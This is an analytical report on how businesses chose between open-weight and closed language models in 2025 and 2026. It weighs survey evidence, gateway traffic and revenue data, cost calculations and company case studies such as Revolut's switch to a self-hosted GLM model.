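Respondents to Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey cared most about performance, and the firm judged open models to be nine to twelve months behind the best closed ones. One respondent started with Llama and DeepSeek for trial projects but moved all production work to closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up". When prices fell, companies mostly moved to the newest model instead of saving money on an older one. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had switched provider.

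By contrast, the developers in SlashData's survey ranked model performance among their smallest difficulties with open models. They complained more about deploying and scaling them, maintaining and updating them, and managing the hardware and its cost. Open models had improved a great deal in the ten months between the surveys, which may account for some of the difference. SlashData also asked this question only of people who were using open models. That would have excluded people like Menlo's respondent, who had given up on them, so the answers probably understate how many people found the models too weak.

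Lack of staff makes deployment harder. The executives Wang and colleagues surveyed cited their companies' limited AI talent and how quickly closed models were improving. They had also moved from fine-tuning toward better prompts, as Goyal's customers had by 2024.

American enterprises were also reluctant to send data to services run by Chinese companies, which made many of the best open models. A company can avoid doing so by running the Chinese weights itself or paying an American provider to run them, but few large enterprises seem to have done either by November 2025, given the 1% share. Tully and colleagues found Chinese models much more popular among start-ups and independent developers.

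Companies cited security in favor of both open and proprietary tools. When leaders in McKinsey's survey preferred proprietary tools, they gave "security, risk, and control over system" as a top reason 72% of the time. A company has far more control over a model on its own servers, but it also has to secure those servers and fix whatever goes wrong, and some executives would rather have a contract with a supplier that does this for them. Uncertainty about long-term support and updates was a barrier for 45%. Trust in the closed developers had also grown. About 80% of the enterprises that Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable using models directly from these developers, up from about 40% in March 2024.

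### Why others wanted to move

Cost was the main reason for change in 2026. Marchandon reported in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* that 59% of Capgemini's respondents said AI spending had run significantly over budget or expectations, by 24% on average. The proportion worried about costs had risen from 45% to 53% in a year. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that customers might move to cheaper options, including open-weight models. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning shows little more than that Anthropic thought this possible.

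This doesn't necessarily conflict with Menlo's finding that companies paid for performance and ignored price, because bills had grown since then. The large enterprises surveyed by Wang and colleagues spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models, up from $4.5 million two years before, and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. At that level of spending, even a modest saving on routine work can pay for the engineers needed to achieve it.

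How much a company saves overall is less certain. An open model's price per token doesn't include the cost of the staff who maintain it. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI cost less to implement than comparable proprietary tools. But executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey reported that the total costs of owning open and closed models were converging, because closed developers had cut their prices.

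Few of the companies surveyed planned to stop using closed models altogether. Marchandon reported that half of Capgemini's respondents would keep them for tasks complex enough to justify the price, and that 61% of the 259 asked about their choice of models expected to use several. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the largest companies were already testing or using at least three families of models.

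Control mattered too, though respondents cited it less often than cost. Mozilla reported that developers' top reasons for choosing models were cost and privacy, and that 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership. A SlashData researcher described this as a clear shift toward control and flexibility over raw capability, but those percentages are modest for such a strong claim.

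### Who asked, and who answered

Nearly every sponsor had a stake in the result. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, which sells access to both open and closed models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and urges companies to be "owners, not renters". McKinsey and Capgemini sell advice to companies choosing between models. All these ties are public, and the two investment firms disclosed theirs in the reports.

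The investors' surveys show how much the choice of respondents can matter. Tully and colleagues, at a firm that backs Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models in late 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Two months later, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, which backs OpenAI, estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of their respondents' spending. The results could differ this much without either firm distorting anything, because Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding start-ups, where Anthropic is especially strong. Since two well-funded surveys can disagree about which company leads the market, a two-point change in open models' share means very little.

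Sponsors also choose what a survey asks. An advocate for open models would naturally ask whether people use them, while an investor in a closed developer would ask which developers get the money. Either sponsor can collect honest answers and still publish a number that suits its interests.

The respondents weren't a random sample of companies either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents came from a vendor's database and may over-represent businesses that are advanced in AI. SlashData surveyed only people who were already adding AI to their software. All the answers were self-reported, and an executive may not know how much of the company's work each model does.

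Executives may know even less about the AI inside software they buy. Tully and colleagues found that enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made and built the rest. They also reported that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had built its own model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A bank whose programmers use that model could therefore truthfully answer in a survey that it had never chosen an open-weight model.

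## What traffic and price records show

A business that routes requests to models can log every request, whereas an executive may not know which models their company uses. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, has published totals from its logs, as has Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps and runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Open models handled less than half of the tokens on both services in 2025 and more than two-thirds by September 2026. Closed models accounted for nearly all spending in 2025 and, at least on Vercel's gateway, still accounted for most of it a year later.

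### What people sent through OpenRouter in 2025

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The lead authors worked for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, and the others worked for OpenRouter. They could see which model each customer chose, the number of tokens in and out, and the customer's billing location, but not the text. They classed a model as open if its weights were public and as closed if it was available only through a restricted service.

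Under that rule, a request to a DeepSeek model counts as open even when it runs on DeepSeek's own servers. The figures therefore show how attractive open models' prices and abilities were, but give very little information about the privacy and control that come with self-hosting.

Open models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Over the year they averaged just under 27% of all tokens, with Chinese models at 13.0% and other open models at 13.7%. The Chinese share grew much faster, from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens, more than Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Mistral's open models combined.

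Use of open-weight models rose when developers released strong ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first few weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues took this as a sign of production work rather than experiments. The sustained use could also have come from hobbyists who had found a model they liked, and the study's breakdown by task partly supports that explanation.

About 52% of open models' tokens went to roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming came second, with 15 to 20%. OpenRouter estimated these shares by running a Google text classifier on the first 1,000 characters of a random 0.25% of requests. The sample is large, but it includes only customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A company with confidential code has more reason to refuse that offer than someone writing fantasy stories,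 so the sample may overstate roleplay.

It is also unclear how much of the roleplay was sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues count adult content as roleplay in one version of the study but list it as a separate category in the web version. Adult content made up 15.4% of roleplay tokens across open and closed models combined.

The paper suggests that people chose open models for roleplay because these models filter content less and are easier to customise. That may be part of the reason, but closed models still handled 42% of all roleplay tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Use also varied widely among the open models. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's use, while programming made up 40 to 60% of Qwen's. For all Chinese open models together, programming and technology (39%) had overtaken roleplay (33%).

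Sceptics in 2025 could fairly have said that much of open models' traffic was entertainment, but not that all of it was, or that nobody was using the models.

### How a fifth of the tokens becomes 4% of the revenue

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared use with revenue in OpenRouter's records from May to September 2025. Open models had 20.67% of the tokens but only 4.18% of the revenue. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, written for the Linux Foundation's members, Nagle (2025) gave the same result in round numbers, with closed models having 80% of the use and 96% of the revenue at six times the price of open models. Frank Nagle is an economist at MIT who also advises the foundation, a non-profit trade association that supports open-source software.

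A short calculation shows how both shares can be true. Suppose customers buy 100 units of tokens, 20 of them from open models at $1 each and 80 from closed models at $6 each. They pay $20 for the open tokens and $480 for the closed ones, so open models get $20 out of $500, or 4%. In general, if *s* is open models' share of tokens and a closed token costs *k* times as much as an open one:

open share of revenue = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *k*)

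With *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 6, open models' share of revenue is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 6), or 4%. At the same price ratio, they would need 86% of the tokens to get half of the revenue.

OpenRouter doesn't publish what customers paid, so Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest nonzero price any provider charged. By this estimate, Anthropic earned $2.7 million in the week of September 14, and DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, earned $76,000.

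Competition explains much of the price difference. Sixteen providers sold DeepSeek V3 on OpenRouter, and customers could switch to the cheapest, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Providers of DeepSeek V3 also have no training costs to recover, because DeepSeek has already paid them. Open models' tiny share of revenue is therefore partly due to how little providers can charge for them. These low prices are good for companies that build on the models but worrying for investors in the companies that train them.

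Comparing different models on OpenRouter in 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Many of the cheapest models were also weak, so this doesn't show how customers would respond if one model's price fell while its quality stayed the same.

### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

Nagle and Yue also estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models wherever one was both cheaper and better. For example, customers were paying $2.00 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored higher on tests of science questions and programming puzzles. In such cases, Nagle and Yue assumed that all of the closed model's traffic would move to an open one and counted the price difference as a saving.

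They did this for every closed model in each week from June to August 2025, using four benchmarks and three rules for choosing the replacement: the highest score, the lowest price or the best value. If no open model beat a closed model, they kept that model's customers where they were. Depending on the benchmark and the rule, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their total spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.

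Nagle and Yue then applied that percentage, 70.6%, to the whole market. They started from Menlo Ventures' estimate of spending in the first half of 2025, which they put at $8.6 billion. Assuming exponential growth, they arrived at $35.1 billion for the full year, and so at savings of $24.8 billion. Two other estimates of the market's size, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave larger savings, up to $48.3 billion.

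The paper's market estimate was probably much too high. For it to be right, companies would have had to spend three times as much in the second half of the year as in the first. A few weeks after the paper came out, Menlo estimated the whole year's spending on access to models at $12.5 billion. If that figure covers roughly the same purchases, the estimated saving falls to about $8.8 billion, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

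The larger assumption is that a model with a higher benchmark score would do the customer's work at least as well. Much of the traffic that Nagle and Yue moved belonged to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, and more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter was for programming and technology. Their programming benchmark consists of competition puzzles, so a model can score higher on it and still be worse at changing a large program that other people wrote. It may also write much more text to reach an answer, in which case a 90% lower price per token cuts the bill by less than 90%.

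Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could have got part of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. They also estimated that, without open models, customers across the market would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025. This is the better estimate of what open models actually saved their users, though it uses the same benchmarks and the same inflated market size.

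Nagle and Yue list several explanations for why customers paid six times as much for closed models, and some are real drawbacks of switching that the price per token leaves out. A team that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model has to redo much of that work for another. As in the surveys, some buyers want a contract with a large supplier, or worry about security when the model or the provider is foreign. A closed model may also be more reliable, or invent fewer facts, in ways that benchmarks don't measure. These drawbacks would make the true saving from switching smaller than the estimate, and could reduce it to zero.

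Other explanations involve mistakes or habit. Some buyers hadn't heard of the newer open models. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents might intercept their queries to a foreign model even if it ran on their own machines. A manager may also choose OpenAI because nobody will blame them for it. Better information could remove some of these obstacles, and buyers who then switched to open models would save money.

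The data can't show how much each explanation contributes. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. But this gap includes the effects of all hidden costs and mistakes, and it wasn't statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. They write in the paper that the pattern doesn't necessarily mean the market is inefficient. Nagle was less cautious in the summary for the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in people using more open software, and called the pattern an inefficiency with billions of dollars at stake.

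### The surge of 2026

By late August 2026, open models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter among the models that Tunguz could identify by name. Aubakirova and colleagues had thought that the open share had settled at roughly 30%.

The shift to open models was even faster on Vercel's gateway, whose monthly reports give spending as well as tokens. Open models had 7% of its tokens at the end of 2025, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The June figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reported the August figures, and Banyan Hill reported the September ones. The last column shows how many times as much a closed token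 cost as an open one, calculated by working backwards from the formula.

| 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | About 8 |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | About 8 |

Until June, the growth came mostly from very cheap models. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely moved. July's increase in spending came entirely from Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel considers them the first open models to do a significant amount of the work that customers had previously given to closed ones. If so, their use is stronger evidence of quality than DeepSeek's much larger volume,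 because customers paid more for them when cheaper open models were available.

In June, about 12% of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production. Open models accounted for about 29% of tokens on Vercel's gateway that month, but just under 4% of spending.

In a widely repeated comparison, open models' share of the gateway's daily tokens rose from 28.4% on June 24 to a record 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). June 24 was a Wednesday and August 22 a Saturday, when office software presumably sends fewer requests. The monthly averages are a safer guide because they don't depend on a single day, and they show the same rise.

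In its June and July reports, Vercel counted only four open developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which leaves out Qwen and gpt-oss and so understates the open share. It values all use at list prices, so its spending figures are estimates that ignore private discounts. It also revises earlier months. It first gave April's open share as 11%, but TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* later reported 13%. These problems are too small to reverse the overall trend, in which the open share rose from about a tenth to nearly three-quarters.

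Anthropic took at least 61% of spending on the gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. In Vercel's November report, its share had fallen to about 32%, half its level the previous December, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. OpenAI's gain accounts for only about a fifth of Anthropic's loss. Some of the rest probably went to open models, but Google and the makers of image and video models also compete for that money.

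Evidence from outside the gateways supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, found that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of use dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Companies were moving to cheaper models, but a cheaper model isn't always an open one. On Vercel's gateway in July, 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added went to GPT-5 nano, the cheapest closed model in that family.

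### Cheap tokens and enormous totals

News reports in late 2026 often compared the traffic of Chinese and American models on OpenRouter. In the week of October 5, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens and American ones 19.0 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These add up to only 106 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens, so the comparison must leave out many smaller models. In the week ending November 22, the six Chinese models among the top nine processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models don't necessarily have open weights, so neither count gives the exact share of traffic that went to open-weight models.

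Closed models lost most of their share on OpenRouter, but their use there still grew very quickly because total traffic grew even faster. OpenRouter processed about 7 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 and about thirty times as many a year later. If closed models still had the 31% share that Tunguz measured in August, they were processing around 65 trillion tokens a week by November, more than ten times as many as the year before.

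Around the end of November, DeepSeek passed 100 trillion tokens in one week, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. More than 40 providers were selling its V4.1 Flash model. Customers paid on average about $0.65 per million output tokens and $0.0094 per million input tokens. The input price was so low because providers charge very little for text the model has recently processed. In late 2025 a typical OpenRouter request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At that ratio, 100 trillion DeepSeek tokens would cost about $5 million, less than twice what Nagle and Yue estimated that Anthropic's customers spent on OpenRouter in one week of September 2025.

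Most of those tokens were probably input, and software agents produce a lot of it. An agent fixing a program may send the same files to the model again at every step, and the gateway counts all the tokens each time. Low prices encourage people to build software this way. A tenfold rise in tokens can therefore reflect a much smaller rise in useful work.

Free offers increase the totals further. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free on OpenRouter, was among the ten most-used models in DeepSeek's record week. Closed developers also make free offers. In 2025, xAI gave away so much use of its coding model that Aubakirova and colleagues left it out of one of their comparisons.

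### Use that no gateway records

Most companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic do so directly or through a large cloud provider, and none of that traffic passes through OpenRouter. In late 2025 OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion in October, according to a16z. Adding OpenAI's direct traffic to OpenRouter's would reduce open models' share from a third to about 3.5%. The true share was presumably higher, because many customers buy open models directly from DeepSeek or from providers such as Together and Fireworks, but including Google's and Anthropic's direct sales would lower the estimate.

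Gateway customers also differ from buyers who can't switch models quickly, such as a bank with a three-year contract. People use OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway largely to compare models and switch between them by changing a line of code. In November, Vercel found that three-quarters of the teams using a model had moved to another within a month of the model's peak. Clubic pointed out that this is hardly surprising among people who chose a tool for switching.

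Nagle and Yue argue that this bias strengthens their conclusion, since even people who like to experiment mostly chose closed models in 2025. Their argument is reasonable for customers who buy by the token, but it doesn't cover organisations that run open models on their own hardware. Gateways don't record these organisations' use, and they may be the most committed users. Aubakirova and colleagues make the same point about models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Those models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell during 2025, but they are the models that people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown.

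Download counts give a rough view of this hidden use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiles weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The average of about 2,600 downloads per model is good evidence that interest in open weights extends far beyond the few models that dominate the gateways. These counts can't be converted into a share of total usage, because closed models have no comparable downloads.

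Download counts also don't measure how much anyone uses a model, or whether they use it at all. A hospital that downloads a model once and runs it on every ward for two years adds one to the count. A programmer whose testing software downloads a fresh copy every night adds 365 a year, and a company that sends a billion tokens a day to an inference provider adds none.

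## What builders reported gaining and losing

Revolut, a digital bank in London, hosts models itself, so no gateway counts its use. In autumn 2026 David Abitbol, who runs its AI infrastructure, told conferences in New York and Berlin that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM had become the default coding model for about 2,000 engineers, at about a tenth of the previous cost. Other builders said that open models let them train on their own data, keep that data private, stop depending on one supplier, or get answers much faster from specialised chips. All of these benefits have drawbacks, but companies usually describe the benefits in more detail.

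### Revolut's 90% saving

Revolut tried Google's Gemini in January 2026 and then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The bank gave each engineer a Claude budget of $300 a month, which ran out before the end of the month, according to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*. In April it began running GLM itself, on graphics chips that cost the same whether they are busy or idle. It could therefore drop the limits, and engineers began using AI to search the company wiki and handle support tickets as well as to write code.

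News reports differ on what fell by 90%. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* reports a 90% fall in total spending on AI for coding, while Xataka reports a price of about $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of what comparable closed models cost. If the engineers used many more tokens once the limits were gone, total spending would have fallen by less than the price.

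A rough calculation can test the claimed 90% saving. If all 2,000 engineers had used up their $300 monthly limit, Revolut would have paid $600,000 a month. It now runs GLM on 56 Nvidia B200 chips. Belgian research centre imec collected advertised hardware prices in July 2026 for *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* At those prices, renting 56 chips would cost about $216,000 a month, 64% less than $600,000. Buying them and spreading the price over five years would cost about $42,000 a month, or 93% less. According to Digitalic, Abitbol hasn't said whether Revolut owns or rents the chips. Digitalic also cites an analysis according to which the 90% figure leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs. A 90% saving on hardware is therefore plausible if Revolut owns the chips, but it hasn't been established for the whole operation.

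Abitbol also reported that coding time fell by about 60%, and the time from taking on a task to finishing it by about 70%. Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that Revolut didn't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of removing the token limits. Engineers with unlimited Claude might have improved as much or more.

Revolut still uses Claude for some work, despite the word "entirely" in the headline of TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. GLM reads only text, so a router sends work involving images to closed models, and engineers keep a small budget for using closed models on the hardest problems. Making GLM usable also took skilled work. At first it took about 14 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. Revolut's team cut that to 1.7 seconds on the same chips, partly by storing numbers at lower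 precision and limiting how much text the model could consider at once.

### Savings with several causes

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending while its token use kept growing, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, listed cheaper default models first among his methods, though he said only that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting" to GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. The company had also begun routing each request to a suitable model and had raised its cache hit rate from 5% to 60%.

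Medisetty (2026) explains in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that a cache hit, which is input the provider has recently processed, can cost a tenth of the normal price. At that discount, raising the share of cached input from 5% to 60% cuts the average price of input by 52%, ignoring the charge for storing the text. Input makes up most of a coding agent's tokens, so caching alone could explain most of Coinbase's saving. Armstrong doesn't report how much of the saving came from open models.

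Medisetty, an Uber engineer, measured falls of 34% in the company's cost per request and 52% in its cost per session, with the model held fixed so that switching models wouldn't affect the results. The figures therefore don't support Gergely's judgment in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that open models were the biggest single reason for these savings. Uber does save money by switching to open models, too. The most expensive open model it tested for reviewing code cost $0.30 per review, against $0.50 for the cheapest closed model and $2.50 for the most expensive.

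Gergely also wrote that the telephone company AT&T had cut its AI bill by 56% with a 2% loss of quality. But the statement he quotes covers only some advanced tasks, whose cost fell by as much as 56% after AT&T began routing requests between models. The company still used leading closed models to write complex code.

SAP, the German business-software company, may not belong on this list. Its finance chief told Reuters in October 2026 that it had replaced some of the most expensive models in its products and expected more than €2 billion in efficiency gains over two years. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* calls the replacements open-weight. The Reuters report, carried in CNA's *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives*, says only that they cost less. SAP could have switched to cheap closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, all of which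 already supply it.

The companies measured these savings themselves, and one whose switch had gone badly would have little reason to announce it. Failures appear mostly as episodes in success stories. For example, *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, published by Nebius, which hosts models for Revolut, describes how the bank's financial-crime team tried two open models that didn't work. DeepSeek R1 couldn't take in enough text, and access to Kimi K2 became unreliable under heavy load. Nobody knows how many other teams gave up after similar failures, so a company can't use these success stories to estimate how likely its own switch is to work.

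### What a finished task costs

Most of these accounts don't say whether the cheaper model did the work equally well. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, tested this on its own code. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues took changes that Databricks engineers had already made, described the goal of each without giving the solution, and asked several models to make the change. They judged the results with tests the models hadn't seen. Some early scores were suspiciously high because models could find the original solution in the project's history, so the team cut off access to it.

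GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.94, and the two were statistically tied on quality. The open model saved 34%, which is substantial but far less than 90%. Databricks serves GLM and sells software for switching between models, so it gains if others copy it, but its method is much easier to judge than a percentage given by a chief executive.

The price per token was a poor guide to these costs. Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet therefore cost more per task, at $2.09, and it completed 81% of the tasks while Opus completed 87%. Changing the harness, the program that feeds files to a model and carries out its commands, sometimes altered the cost of the same model more than twofold without affecting quality. A company could therefore save more by changing its harness than by switching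 from Opus to GLM.

### When self-hosting is cheaper

A company that rents or buys its own hardware pays by the hour, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the hardware produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost / millions of tokens produced per hour

Take a machine that costs $20 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens per second, or 18 million an hour. These figures are illustrative.

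| Share of capacity used | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 million | $1.11 |
| 50% | 9 million | $2.22 |
| 20% | 3.6 million | $5.56 |
| 10% | 1.8 million | $11.11 |

In late 2026, customers were paying about $0.65 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, $3 for Amazon's Ergo and $15 for Kimi K3. Even at full use, the machine in the example would produce tokens at a higher cost than DeepSeek's price. Its tokens would cost less than Ergo's at 50% use and less than K3's even at 10%. However, a $20-an-hour machine almost certainly couldn't run models that large at close to 5,000 tokens per second.

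Low hardware use is normal because developers send most of their requests during working hours, but the company has to buy enough hardware for the busiest moment and pay for it all night. According to imec, published data show average use of 15 to 22% of capacity on systems that serve companies' own developers.

The formula also leaves out input, which providers charge for separately. imec gave the same 64 programming tasks to several models on different hardware. On a rented machine with eight B200 chips, GLM-5.2 produced only about 175 tokens per second in total, which comes to $67 per million output tokens at imec's rental price of about $42 an hour. All 64 tasks still cost less on that machine ($71) than through the official GLM service ($92) or with Opus 4.8 ($98). Coding agents read far more than they write, and the paid services charge for input as well as output.

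By contrast, running the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost more on rented hardware ($7.19) than through DeepSeek's own service ($2.13), which charges very little for cached text. Up to 98% of a coding agent's input can come from the cache. A company that bought the hardware would have to keep it 89% busy for five years to match DeepSeek's price, whereas the GLM machine had to be only 15% busy to beat the price of GLM's own service. Typical use is barely above 15%, and imec didn't count electricity or maintenance.

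Even then, few people could share the machine. When eight people used GLM-5.2 at once, tasks took about three times as long as with Opus 4.8. imec hadn't tuned its serving software, and Revolut's experience suggests that tuning can help a great deal, but a company without engineers to do it would probably get something closer to imec's result. The consultancy ML6 estimates that running a model like GLM-5.2 on one rented system, with no backup, costs a total of about $35,000 a month, so a company that spends $5,000 a month on closed models wouldn't save money by switching.

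A builder can use an open model without hosting it by paying an inference provider to run it. Many American start-ups do this, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Dubach argues in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open weights limit what any service can charge, even if most users never host a model themselves.

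### From a closed model to one's own

Builders who want more than a lower price can train an open model for their own work. Alder Mutual, the hypothetical insurer, might start with its customer letters, which a closed model drafts. It would save each request with the draft its staff accepted or corrected. Once the task stopped changing, it would test several open models on some of these examples. If one was nearly good enough, Alder would fine-tune it on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the accepted letters more likely.

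A company can add reinforcement learning for work that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Before relying on the new model, Alder would send it a small share of real requests and compare the results. It would probably keep the closed model for unusual letters.

Whether this saves money depends on the number of requests. Suppose data preparation, training and testing cost $100,000. If the new model cuts the price of a letter from one cent to a tenth of a cent, Alder saves $8,100 a month on its 900,000 requests and recovers the money in just over a year. With ten times as many requests, it would take about five weeks.

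In 2024 and early 2025, many companies' volumes were still small, and a better general model often arrived before a custom one had paid for itself. On Latent Space, Effron recalled companies that had trained models for their own fields and then been "kind of cooked" as general models improved. Goyal's customers had found that a good prompt was often enough. These explanations rest mostly on recollection, since companies seldom publish the costs and returns of models they abandoned. By 2026, the open models that companies could start from were much stronger, agents were using far more tokens, and swyx thought training tools had become easier to use.

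Pinterest trains open models on its own data for its shopping and search assistant, among other uses. According to Gergely, its chief executive told investors that these models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models and gave better results. The better results are plausible because Pinterest has data on its users' tastes that no model developer has, but he gave no test results.

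The legal-software company Harvey did publish results, from 100 tasks in its own benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the number of tasks Kimi 2.6 completed correctly from 11 to 15, while Anthropic's Opus completed 14, Tunguz reported. The tasks cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus. A difference of one task in 100 could easily be luck, and both models failed about 85. The cost difference is harder to dismiss, but Kimi did nearly as well as Opus even without fine-tuning, so most of the saving probably came from the choice of model rather than the fine-tuning.

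Cursor had a commercial reason to train its own model. It pays Anthropic and OpenAI for their models while competing with both, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from the open weights of Kimi K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team first continued the model's original training, with an emphasis on code, and then used reinforcement learning in an environment closely resembling Cursor's editor.

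Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. A company's own benchmark may favour a model trained on similar data, so the independent results for Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, are better evidence. Composer 2.5, also built from Kimi's weights, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6.

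Cognition has said less about its base models. It trained SWE-1.5, released in October 2025, on what it called a leading open-source base model. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Willison noted that neither Cognition nor Cursor seemed willing to name the base of the models they released that day. An anonymous commenter under mekpro's forum post *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence* wrote that Cognition's later model also came from Kimi, but that comment is too weak a source to settle the matter. Both companies avoided the cost of training a model from scratch, but they depend on other developers to release better base models.

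### Faster answers from specialised chips

Anyone with a model's weights can arrange to run it on faster chips, such as those made by the American company Cerebras, whereas customers of a closed service have to wait for the developer to do so. A graphics chip serving one user spends much of its time fetching weights from separate memory. Cerebras shortens that time by building a far larger chip with memory beside the processors.

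Cognition ran SWE-1.5 on Cerebras chips at up to 950 tokens per second, which it said was 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those speeds, a 3,000-token change to a program takes about 3 seconds instead of 41. But the two systems differ in both model and chip. Cerebras' *Case Study* (2026) reports that the later SWE-1.6 runs up to about five times as fast on its chips as on graphics processors. This is a better measure of the hardware's contribution, though it is a maximum reported by the seller.

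The user may notice a smaller speedup than that, because a coding agent also spends time compiling programs and running tests, which a faster model doesn't shorten. A company that designs its product around a thousand tokens per second also depends on the few chipmakers that can supply that speed.

### Keeping the data and the model

Self-hosting a model keeps a company's confidential prompts on its own machines. SAP (2025) gave this as a reason for running models from Mistral, Meta and others in environments it controls. The claim comes from a product announcement, not an audit, so it describes how the system should work. A company that hosts a model also has to secure it.

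Keeping data in-house doesn't satisfy every customer. SAP's finance chief said that public agencies and companies in regulated industries increasingly exclude models because of where they come from. Revolut uses only GLM's weights and sends no data to Z.ai's service, but a customer that refuses all Chinese models would presumably still refuse it.

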